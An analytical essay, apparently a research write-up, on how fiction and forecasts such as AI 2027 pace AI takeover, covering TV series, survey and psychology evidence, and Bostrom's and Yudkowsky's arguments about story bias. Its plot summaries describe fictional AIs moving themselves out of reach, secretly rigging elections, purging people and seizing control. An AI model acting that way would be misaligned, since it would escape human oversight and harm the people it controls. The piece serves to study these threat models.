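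The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* supports using such scenarios in a limited way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to organise planning rather than planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario used this way has to be plausible and demanding, but its exact probability matters less. However, planners usually work with several scenarios, while most readers of *AI 2027* have probably read only one.

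The thriller style also helps to explain why so many people read the forecast. Chronicles without characters are usually hard to read, and a forecast full of computing figures is even harder. Lifland thought Alexander's rewriting had contributed a great deal to the success, which far exceeded the team's expectations. Video versions reached millions more people, according to 80,000 Hours. The writers avoided the small readership that chronicles usually get, partly by accepting the risk that Marcus describes.

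### How the dates have held up

The title led many readers to think the writers firmly expected superhuman AI in 2027. Asked at the launch whether the team really thought things would move so fast, Alexander answered "Sort of no" in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median, the date by which he thought the chance was 50%, had already moved to 2028. Most of the others had later medians.

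The AI 2027 team kept the 2027 date partly because a dated chronicle is hard to revise. Lifland told AXRP that moving the main events by a year, or making them happen half as fast, would have required a lot of rewriting. The team also kept a single company well ahead of its rivals, although the real race had become closer by the time they published. Each event in a chronicle depends on earlier ones, so writers may keep an assumption from the first draft even after they stop believing it.

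By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all mental work, had moved to about 2030. Some people took this as an admission that the scenario had failed. But the year he considered most likely had changed less, and Lifland said Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

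*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. Measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. On one programming test, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year, and the leading American companies were at most two months apart instead of the predicted three to nine.

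At a pace of 65%, January 2027, which was 21 months after publication, moves to December 2027 (21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months). By the same calculation, December 2027 moves to about May 2029. The AI Futures Project likewise got a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, then changed this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Marcus was right that a delay early in the chain would push back everything after it. However, he expected the scenario to be wrong "by years if not decades", and this estimate put the delay at one to two and a half years.

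Forecasts have since moved in the other direction too. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can fully automate programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, a post on LessWrong. The post rates 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were either just emerging or not yet testable. Without those 22, the figure is 27 out of 31, or 87%. Most of the predictions that could be checked by then were about the period before the story's intelligence explosion, which its writers had always considered the easiest part to forecast.

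In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a longer chronicle, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The year in its title is thirteen years later than the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is a proposal, not a prediction. It shows governments acting as the writers hope they will.

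## Serialized television and longer story time

A chronicle covers long periods by leaving out most scenes. Television writers can keep them because a series has room for many more scenes than a film. An American network drama runs for 43 minutes without advertisements and usually has 22 to 24 episodes a season (García, 2016, *A Storytelling Machine*). Even 22 episodes last almost 16 hours, about as long as nine average films. If fictional catastrophes were so quick because of limited screen time, long series should contain slower ones.

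A series with a longer running time doesn't necessarily cover a longer period. Each full season of *24* (2001–10), a thriller about the counter-terrorism agent Jack Bauer, covers a single day in 24 episodes, with a clock on screen. The media scholar Jason Mittell (2015) notes in *24 begins by establishing its norms of temporality and split-screen composition* that the cuts move between places without skipping any time. Russell T Davies's *Years and Years* (2019) follows a British family from 2019 to 2034 in six episodes of about an hour. *Person of Interest* (2011–16), a crime series about AI surveillance, covers a period between these two in length.

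| Series | Running time | Story time | Approximate ratio of story time to running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *24*, one season | 17 hours | 1 day | 1.4 to 1 |
| *Person of Interest* | 74 hours | about 5 years | 600 to 1 |
| *Years and Years* | 6 hours | 15 years | 22,000 to 1 |

At the pace of *Years and Years*, the 74 hours of *Person of Interest* could have covered about 185 years, long enough to show people losing control of AI over several generations. These figures are rough calculations from the number and length of the episodes, excluding advertisements.

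Davies covers fifteen years partly by skipping ten of them. The first episode jumps from 2019 to 2024, and the last jumps from 2029 to 2034. In between, he spends about an episode on each year.

### What the extra hours are good for

Many recent series tell what Mittell's *Complex TV* (2015) calls "a cumulative narrative that builds over time", instead of returning everything to normal at the end of each episode. Characters remember earlier events, and damage to the sets remains visible. This helps a series depict slow change, because viewers who have spent hours in the earlier world can recognise what is missing.

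In the second episode of *Years and Years*, Celeste, an accountant, loses her job to AI, and she and her husband, Stephen, have to sell their London house. A bank failure then wipes out the proceeds overnight. They move in with Stephen's grandmother, Muriel, and three episodes later Celeste resents being treated as an unpaid servant. The audience can follow how AI affects one family over these episodes, though no single scene shows it changing the economy.

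Mittell also borrows the critic Seymour Chatman's distinction between "kernels", the events on which a plot depends, and "satellites", which a writer could cut without confusing anyone. Viewers of a long series enjoy guessing which is which. A writer could use this uncertainty to portray a gradual loss of control. For example, a hospital might let software book its appointments in the first season, and in the fourth a doctor might discover that nobody can overrule it.

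A series can also have many storylines, and García says the most ambitious ones can develop more than ten in an episode. Separate storylines could follow a clerk, a minister and a soldier, which would suit a change that happens everywhere at once. García also quotes the scholar Robin Nelson, who thought the longer form allowed writers to show "the consequences of actions over time".

### Why the crises return

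Advertisements divide a network drama into four acts, according to García, so each act lasts about 11 minutes. Thompson found that the parts of a film last 25 to 35 minutes. Network writers have more hours to fill than film writers and need turning points more than twice as often. A season of 22 episodes has 88 acts, and viewers can change channel at the end of any of them.

Seasons need endings too, even when the writers don't know whether there will be another season. Mittell describes the usual compromise, in which a season ends with a climax, a partial resolution, and a new development that could start the next one. A series with five seasons therefore tends to have at least five crises, however slow its underlying story.

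American television companies want a popular series to continue indefinitely, so, in Mittell's words, the industry "equates success with an infinite middle". This makes a gradual loss of control hard to pace, even if the story needs no climax, because the situation has to keep getting worse and a writer who doesn't know how many years remain can't judge how quickly to worsen it. The producers of *Lost* complained that they had to "tap-dance" to delay their story until, during the third season, they negotiated an end date three seasons away.

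Fox's *Reunion* (2005) was meant to follow six friends over two decades, with each episode set in a different year. Fox cancelled it after nine episodes, leaving its murder mystery unsolved. Mittell calls the series a cautionary example for executives and fans, who learned that a long story might never reach its end.

### *Person of Interest*

Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, has built a surveillance system for the US government that predicts terrorist attacks. The Machine, as he calls it, also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. For each murder, Finch secretly receives the Social Security number of someone involved, but he doesn't know whether that person is the victim or the killer. He and John Reese, a former CIA officer, try to prevent the crime.

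Executives initially wanted *Person of Interest* to avoid explaining where its numbers came from, according to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*. Creator Jonathan Nolan and fellow showrunner Greg Plageman insisted that the series was about AI. They kept most of the AI material in the background at first and brought it forward over five seasons.

| Season | Episodes | What changes gradually | Where a deadline takes over |
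|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Viewers get used to the Machine's surveillance | Finch and Reese have to prevent a new crime in most episodes |
| 2 | 22 | The Machine proves to have a will of its own and has moved itself to safety | A virus counts down to a phone call that will give whoever answers full access |
| 3 | 23 | A rival AI, Samaritan, goes from abandoned project to working system | Samaritan's backers stage a terrorist attack so that officials will switch it on |
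| 4 | 22 | Samaritan reshapes society in secret while the heroes hide | Samaritan corners the Machine, and Finch has to save part of it in a briefcase |
| 5 | 13 | Samaritan tightens its control | The heroes race to destroy it with a computer virus |

Viewers first hear of Samaritan in the 56th of 103 episodes, more than 39 hours into the series. By then they have watched the Machine save people week after week and may have stopped worrying about its cameras. A film could hardly spend that long making an audience comfortable with surveillance before showing how a less scrupulous system would use it.

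Samaritan is then active for 35 episodes, or about 25 hours, during which most people don't know it exists. The writers often use the case of the week to reveal one small part of what it is doing. In "Prophets", for example, a pollster can't understand how he got an election wrong, and it turns out that Samaritan rigged it. This is a neat way to portray a diffuse process, since each case fits in one episode and together the cases show the larger process.

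The weekly cases also keep bringing the story back to a timescale of about a day. Nolan told Gizmodo that the characters could never ignore a murder due in the next 24 hours, even while they were trying to defeat "an angry God". A threatened stranger gives the audience an outcome to worry about within the episode, whereas Samaritan's overall power may not change in that time.

Danger to regular characters creates less suspense, because viewers expect them back next week. The *Person of Interest* writers killed one of their regulars, the detective Joss Carter, in the third season. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Defend Shocking Twist, Talk Unscripted Kiss* (2013), Plageman recalled that a similar death on *NYPD Blue*, where he had worked earlier, crushed viewers, but they kept watching because "they knew that anything could happen".

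The fourth season's finale comes closest to a loss of control that nobody notices. Control, the official who nominally runs the surveillance programme, learns that Samaritan is planning a "correction" and expects a bomb at the Supreme Court. This gives the story a deadline, but there is no bomb, and the correction turns out to be a quiet purge of people whom Samaritan considers disruptive or disloyal. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections, The 'Terrifying Dystopia'* (2015), Nolan said the next season would consider a society whose members have no idea that something is rearranging their lives, which he called "a terrifying dystopia, the one you can't see".

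Even here, the purge happens on a particular day, and the rest of the finale is a gunfight and a chase. The heroes can keep fighting for two seasons only because they altered Samaritan to overlook their new identities. Samaritan is much stronger than they are but has one useful blind spot, as Vinge's Power does when it fails to notice the cargo.

The final season had less time for Nolan's invisible dystopia than he had expected. In May 2015, he told TVLine that he and Plageman were not planning to end the series with season five. TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Trimmed to 13 Episodes, But Shaw's Not Gone* reported that CBS had cut the season to 13 episodes by that summer's Comic-Con. According to TV Series Finale, Plageman told IGN that they took the cut as "writing on the wall" and decided to make the ending as explosive as possible. He also acknowledged that a sixth season would have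 let them tell these events more slowly. The nine missing episodes would have run about six and a half hours, longer than all of *Years and Years*.

In the finale, Reese dies holding off Samaritan's agents while his friends destroy its last copy. A conflict that took years to develop is thus resolved at the last moment, as in *WarGames*. The shorter season probably made the ending more hurried, but Nolan and Plageman had also ended every earlier season with an emergency, including those with 22 or 23 episodes.

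The struggle between Samaritan and the Machine lasts a few years partly for the sake of pacing and partly because it reflects what Nolan expected in 2014. He predicted roughly human-like AI within five to ten years, and thought that competing systems would probably coexist for a time before any one of them won, if one ever did.

### Slow change in other series

The British series *Humans* (2015–18) starts with humanlike household robots. In the first season, a teenager sees little point in training as a doctor when a robot will soon be able to do the job, and her mother feels that the family's new robot is replacing her. These scenes resemble "With Folded Hands", but the robots are sold everywhere and people choose to buy them. At the end of the second season, a piece of code makes robots all over the world conscious at once, causing accidents that kill more than 100,000 people that day.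 The third season begins a year later and focuses more on the conflict over the robots' rights than on the slow replacement of human workers.

*Battlestar Galactica* opens with humanity's defeat, then shows gradual loss through the number of survivors given in its title sequence, which falls from about 50,000 to below 40,000 over the series. The survivors' flight lasts years, but in the first regular episode, "33", the enemy attacks every 33 minutes.

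*Westworld* (2016–22), which Nolan created with Lisa Joy, includes a takeover that lasts a generation. In the fourth season, a robot uses a parasite to control people's minds. The parasite works poorly on adults, so she must wait for infected children to grow up. Halfway through the season, viewers learn that 23 years have passed and that she now rules the human population. Joy and Nolan skip nearly all of the slow takeover and use the gap as a twist. The remaining episodes are about rebels trying to free people from her control.

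### Form or commissioning

Television writers have shown people gradually losing jobs, privacy and political freedom, but rarely losing control to AI without a villain or a final emergency. *Years and Years* follows a family through most of a decade of slow change, but its main villain is Vivienne Rook, a populist politician, and AI mostly takes jobs in the background. The series ends with the family helping to free the prisoners of a death camp.

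Davies gives the slow causes a scene. In the speech as Mamamia prints it, Muriel tells her family that the state of the world is their fault, because they bought T-shirts for a pound and did nothing when supermarkets replaced "all the women on the till" with machines. Her granddaughters protest that they hate those machines. Muriel names a cause that no villain could represent, but Davies has to have her explain it at the dinner table. The Arts Desk's *Years and Years, Series Finale, BBC One review* describes the ending as "soggy" and the series as having run out of steam.

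Other dramas suggest that serialized television allows more than this. *Mad Men* (2007–15) covers the 1960s through small changes in an advertising agency, and García cites it as an example of slow-paced television. *The Wire* (2002–08) portrays failing institutions in Baltimore, where police commanders reclassify crimes to improve their figures. Christiano's slow scenario includes police who make themselves look better in much the same way. A writer could presumably tell a similar story about a city that hands its decisions to AI, although *The Wire* also gives its detectives one big case each season.

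Commissioning explains part of the gap. *Mad Men* and *The Wire* were on cable channels with shorter seasons, and HBO, which made *The Wire*, had no advertisers to satisfy. Davies had a fixed number of episodes, so he could plan all fifteen years. Nolan and Plageman were working for CBS, which wanted a crime solved in most episodes and could cancel the series every spring. The show's average audience fell from 14.4 million in the second season to 9.4 million in the fourth, as the AI story grew. But CBS had also moved it to a later hour, and cancelled it mainly because Warner Bros., which owned the series, received much of the revenue. The cancellation is therefore poor evidence that viewers dislike slow stories about AI.

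Vince Gilligan's *Pluribus* (2025) isn't about AI, but it is a test of how a more secure commission affects pacing, because Apple ordered two seasons from the start. In the first episode, a virus made from an alien signal joins almost everyone on Earth into a single contented mind, leaving a novelist, Carol Sturka, among the few who are immune. The joined people are kind to her and bring her whatever she asks for, and Gilligan spends long, quiet scenes on her loneliness. But by the end of the season, she has learned that they may be able to convert her within months, and she has acquired an atomic bomb. The risk of cancellation after one season can't explain why Gilligan chose a sudden takeover and then a deadline, because Apple's order had removed that risk.

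## Whether stories change how fast people expect catastrophe to be

Writers have mostly kept to catastrophes that last days to decades, even when they had enough episodes to do otherwise. That would matter outside fiction if audiences came to expect the same pace from a real AI catastrophe. For stories to have this effect, four things would have to be true:

- People get many of their ideas about advanced AI from fiction.
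- They remember its scenarios.
- A scenario that comes easily to mind seems more likely to happen.
- People adopt the scenario's timescale along with its machines and its ending.

Researchers have some evidence about fiction, memory and probability, but very little about timescales.

### What comes to mind

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering. When asked for a very negative future involving robots and AI, many students thought first of *Terminator*. One remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without a prompt, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

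Another described a world in flames, where people run away, fight a civil war against robots, and perhaps live afterwards in smaller civilisations. This resembles the long war in *The Terminator* more than the quick defeat that comes before it.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the interviews can't show that most people get their ideas about AI from films. The students interviewed in 2024–25 also relied less on films, because many had used ChatGPT or similar programs and could reason from that experience.

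People can also remember a scenario without expecting it to happen. Vicsek and Pinter asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they thought would happen. Most considered the films exaggerated but partly plausible. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Several pointed out that films need conflict to attract viewers, so they were correcting for one effect of storytelling. The interviewers did not ask how long a machine takeover would last, so it is unknown whether the students also corrected for pace.

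### Imagining an event and expecting it

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic and tested it in experiments with 877 people. The heuristic usually works, since common things tend to be easy to remember, but it misleads people when something is memorable for another reason.

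Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict more wins. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference in either experiment.

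*Coming to Grips With the Past*, by De Brigard and colleagues, lists several later experiments in which repeatedly imagining a future event also made people think it more likely. In one, by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in 1982, people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest then thought it more likely to happen to them. But in 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms then thought they were less likely to catch it.

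Sherman's result suggests how fiction might affect beliefs about speed. A three-second takeover and an eighty-year loss of influence are both hard to picture, so people who try may decide they are unlikely. A war against robots is easy to picture, partly because so many films have shown one. This is speculation, since the experiments were about elections, football and illness, and measured whether people expected an event rather than how long they expected it to take.

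### What stories change

Experiments with actual stories have had mixed results. In one published in 2018, which they describe in an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots before giving their views on the weapons. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots".

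People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first. The kind of person who watches these films might already be more likely to oppose the weapons. The order of the questions was random, so the added opposition among people reminded of the films is better evidence that films affect opinion, but it appeared only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot films probably have little effect on the general public. But their experiment tested the effect of a reminder, and everyone in it might already have absorbed the same ideas from years of films and jokes.

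Other researchers gave people a story and then measured the effect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics, although many people would have expected it to. In a study by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. So stories can change what people think, but it is hard to predict which beliefs will change.

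### Recent studies of AI risk

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly used news and argument instead of fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale.

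In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, the belief closest to the subject of a takeover film. Hou and colleagues compared the readers only with their own earlier answers, so taking the survey twice could have contributed to the changes.

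Larger changes appeared at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the story of Sable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that the same 89 people gave before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The median estimate after the event was 70%. But the audience had chosen to come, Soares co-wrote the book, and the event combined a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of Sable's story, and even less about the effect of its pace.

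Surveys about the future of AI usually ask when something will happen. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden. About 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 41% expected a very large rise in unemployment. About 68% of those who expected the rise in unemployment thought it would come within ten years, compared with 28% of those who expected uncontrollable machines.

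The Budapest students went further and placed dystopias like those in films 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that this distance lets people accept a frightening idea without feeling any urgency. But a distant catastrophe can still be quick. One person might expect an AI takeover in 2150 that lasts an hour, while another might think a takeover has already begun and will take a century. The Swedish survey covered only the date of arrival, so it can't distinguish their views about speed.

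The wording of a question can also hide beliefs about speed. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various outcomes were "within the next ten years". A person who was certain that people would lose control of AI over the next sixty years could truthfully answer that this was unlikely within ten.

### Skynet as a charismatic threat

Stories might also influence which dangers people think about. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that Skynet gets more attention than it deserves because it is charismatic. They borrow the term from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for a quality that makes people treat a leader as having exceptional powers. Conservationists similarly apply it to animals such as the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more concern than an endangered mole-rat.

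The argument also depends on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If people worry more about Skynet, they have less worry left for climate change, which Agar and Vilaça consider the standard example of an uncharismatic threat. In their view, new evidence about a danger is a good reason to worry more about it, but a well-made film isn't. They also think Skynet crowds out discussion of workers losing their jobs to AI.

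If they are right, charisma would favour faster catastrophes, because many of the dull threats are slow. Gradual disempowerment, for example, has no vivid villain like Skynet.

Agar and Vilaça offer no data for this argument. They also decline to estimate how much worry a hostile superintelligence deserves, which makes it hard to show that people worry about it too much. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the more modest point that a danger isn't necessarily the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about.

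The available evidence mostly suggests that worry about one AI danger does not displace worry about another. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the catastrophic headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants considered these harms more likely than extinction whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, found that messages about extinction engaged people less than messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Neither result shows whether decades of *Terminator* films have drawn attention away from climate change.

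Skynet's fame could even make people take AI catastrophe less seriously. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film.

### A slow disaster made fast

A film can give a slow threat charisma by speeding it up. Agar and Vilaça mention *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change abruptly causes a new ice age. A summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project to test whether the film would make Americans think of climate change as abrupt instead of gradual, using national surveys before, during and after its release. This is very close to testing whether audiences adopt a film's timescale. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studied the film's American audience, reported later in 2004 that the film had affected moviegoers' mental models of the climate as well as their concern.

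*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found that British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became more worried about climate change but thought extreme impacts less likely. German viewers also rated climate change as less probable after seeing the film, although they were more willing to act. A vivid story can apparently frighten people while making its subject seem less likely, contrary to what the availability heuristic would suggest.

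None of this evidence isolates the effect of speed. *The Day After Tomorrow* also has tidal waves, a rescue and heavy snow, any of which could have affected viewers, and there is no slower version to compare it with.

### An experiment on speed alone

No published experiment appears to have varied only the speed of a fictional AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid scenario set in the near future. But the texts also differed in author, subject and argument, so comparing the groups could not isolate the effect of pace.

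A simple experiment could use one short future history, about 800 words long, with three sets of dates.

| Version | First sign of danger | Failed attempt to stop the AI | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 9:00 a.m., 1 March 2040 | 9:20 a.m. | 10:00 a.m. |
| Three years | March 2040 | March 2041 | March 2043 |
| Ninety years | 2040 | 2070 | 2130 |

Every version would have the same machines, mistakes and ending, and the danger would first appear in 2040. A fourth group would read an unrelated story of the same length. All four groups would then answer "If AI systems did take control from people, how long would it take from the first sign of danger until nobody could stop them?" The possible answers would range from seconds to centuries. Participants would also answer separate questions about how likely a takeover is and when it might begin.

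If readers adopt a story's timescale, those who read the ninety-year version should say a catastrophe would take longer than those who read the one-hour version do. They might give that answer only because a number was fresh in their minds, so the researchers should ask again two weeks later, in what looks like a different survey. The researchers should also ask how believable and exciting each version was, in case readers paid more attention to one of them.

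The experiment would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 readers per version. All four versions would need nearly 1,600 readers, compared with 3,000 participants in Hoes and Gilardi's smallest experiment.

Even with a clear result, researchers would need to compare the effect of stories with other causes. Trippenbach and colleagues mention exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. People with this bias might expect AI to become dangerous slowly even if they had never seen a film about it.

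In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want behavioural scientists to simulate future technologies and measure how people respond, as they did with the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. They warn that a brief experiment cannot properly measure effects that take years or generations. Their example of such an effect comes from Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which very fast flying cars eventually lead to the collapse of nation states.

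This affects the proposed experiment in two ways. Participants could say how long they expect a takeover to last, but an hour in a laboratory could not show how they would behave during a ninety-year loss of control. The experiment would also measure the effect of only one story, but the worry is about a lifetime of stories. Rahwan and colleagues add that participants fill gaps in a written scenario with science fiction they already know, so some readers of the ninety-year version might still picture *Terminator*.

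Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that are nearly ready and moderate effects that appear soon. The advice is sensible, but researchers who follow it will tend to leave out slow catastrophes, as filmmakers do. Surveys that question the same people over many years could avoid this problem if they asked both when a catastrophe would come and how long it would last.

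## What can be inferred from the timescales that fiction leaves out

Most fictional takeovers last days to decades, and one can ask what to conclude from that even without an experiment on speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote about this kind of inference in the 2000s, and they gave different advice.

### Bostrom's correction

Bostrom introduced good-story bias in a short passage of *Existential Risks* that begins with a supposition. Suppose people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from television, films and novels. He thought this worth supposing because much of what people hear about the future is fiction. The rest of the argument has four steps:

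1. Storytellers prefer futures that make good stories.
2. People therefore meet those futures more often, and come to find them familiar and real.
3. As a result, they overestimate the probability of dramatic futures and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched.
4. Anyone who suspects this bias in themselves should give dull futures a higher probability and dramatic ones a lower one.

His example of a dull future is the sudden extinction of humanity, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The same reasoning applies to very slow catastrophes if they are equally hard to sell. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

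Bostrom said which direction the correction should go but not how large it should be. He thought the evidence on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous. Many researchers believed that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes, but a then-recent study had found the data consistent with fairly rational estimates. He also warned that a bias in how people judge personal risks might not apply to how they judge the risk of human extinction.

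### Why Yudkowsky would not start from stories

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's film example with approval but argues that correcting for particular distortions is not enough, because a novelist has to pick one possibility while an analyst can spread probability over many. To show this, Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship with a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a shimmering black discus (45%). A forecaster can give a takeover a 30% chance of lasting less than a day and a 25% chance of lasting more than a year, but Cameron had to choose a date for Skynet's attack.

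Yudkowsky also objects to people choosing which possibilities to discuss based on a film. He measures in bits how much evidence it takes to single out one possibility, and each bit halves a list of equally likely ones. If the plot of *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, or about 10³⁰, it takes 98 bits to cut the list to four and only two more to choose among them. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped gathering nearly all of that evidence.

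The film also makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle, so they ask who would win. That question assumes there would be a war, and so does asking whether the war would last three years or thirty. Bostrom's correction would not remove that assumption. A person could move probability from a thirty-year war to a three-second one without ever considering, for example, an AI that takes over one country in an afternoon and needs a century to reach the rest.

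Yudkowsky thinks audiences treat the *Terminator* films as history from some other planet, and ask whether it will repeat itself here. He does not think they believe what they see, since people who had watched the films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. In *Making History Available*, he objects to treating fiction this way because it is not drawn from the same distribution as real events, so adding more films to the sample doesn't help.

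*Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that even if a story provides little evidence, it can suggest a possibility that the reader had never considered and should take seriously. Vinge's three-second prologue could do this for someone who had only imagined long wars, though the reader would then need other grounds for deciding how likely such speed is. One commenter answered that in a sane world people would get these ideas by asking directly what could happen, rather than what would make an entertaining story. The commenter has a good point about timescales, since fiction supplies the fewest ideas about the durations it leaves out.

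### What a count of stories reveals about authors

Yudkowsky does allow one inference from fiction, about what its author believes. Someone once told him that Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful character in *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a man who did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way. That choice is some evidence of what Vinge believed, though he may have made it for reasons other than his own forecast.

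A simple formula helps to show how much evidence such choices provide:

share of stories with a timescale ∝ authors' belief in that timescale × how well it suits a plot

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each timescale's share is the product of its two numbers divided by the sum of all the products. For example, authors might think a takeover has a 40% chance of being sudden, a 20% chance of being middling and a 40% chance of being slow. Middling takeovers might also suit a plot far better, scoring 0.9 against 0.05 for each of the others. The products would then be 0.02, 0.18 and 0.02, which add up to 0.22. Middling takeovers would make up 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 82%, of the stories, although authors consider them the least likely.

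The table compares these authors with others who think a middling takeover very likely. All the numbers are invented.

| Timescale | Suits a plot | Belief of sceptical authors | Their stories | Belief of confident authors | Their stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.05 | 40% | 9% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Middling | 0.9 | 20% | 82% | 80% | 98.6% |
| Slow | 0.05 | 40% | 9% | 10% | 0.7% |

The confident authors believe in middling takeovers four times as strongly as the sceptical authors do, but their share of middling stories is only about a fifth higher. A reader who starts with even odds between the two groups and reads one middling story should be only 55% sure that its author belongs to the confident group. If the story is sudden or slow instead, the reader should be 93% sure that its author belongs to the sceptical group, because sceptical authors are about 13 times as likely to write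 such a story.

A large library can distinguish sceptical authors from confident ones only if the reader knows how well each timescale suits a plot, and nobody has measured that. If sudden and slow takeovers score 0.05, sceptical authors would write about 182 such stories in a thousand and confident authors only 14. If they score 0.8, about 82% of the confident authors' stories would be middling, the same share as the sceptical authors' at 0.05. So a library with this mix could come from sceptical authors and a strong pacing filter, or from confident authors and a very weak one.

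Many authors may not be forecasting. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can’t Predict the Future* (2026) quotes Ursula K. Le Guin's view that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive". If authors ignored probability and chose timescales only to suit their plots, 90% of stories would be middling, based on the scores in the table. That is between the figures for sceptical and confident authors, so a reader could easily mistake writers with no opinion for writers with a moderately strong one.

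It takes evidence from outside a story, such as what its authors have said, to tell whether they chose a timescale because they believed it or because it suited the story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares slowed Sable down although they thought a sudden leap plausible. They also set the story as soon as possible, mainly because a story close to the present is easier to write, but were uncertain whether such a situation would really arise soon. A reader who took the story as their forecast would therefore overestimate their confidence in a slow expansion and an early date.

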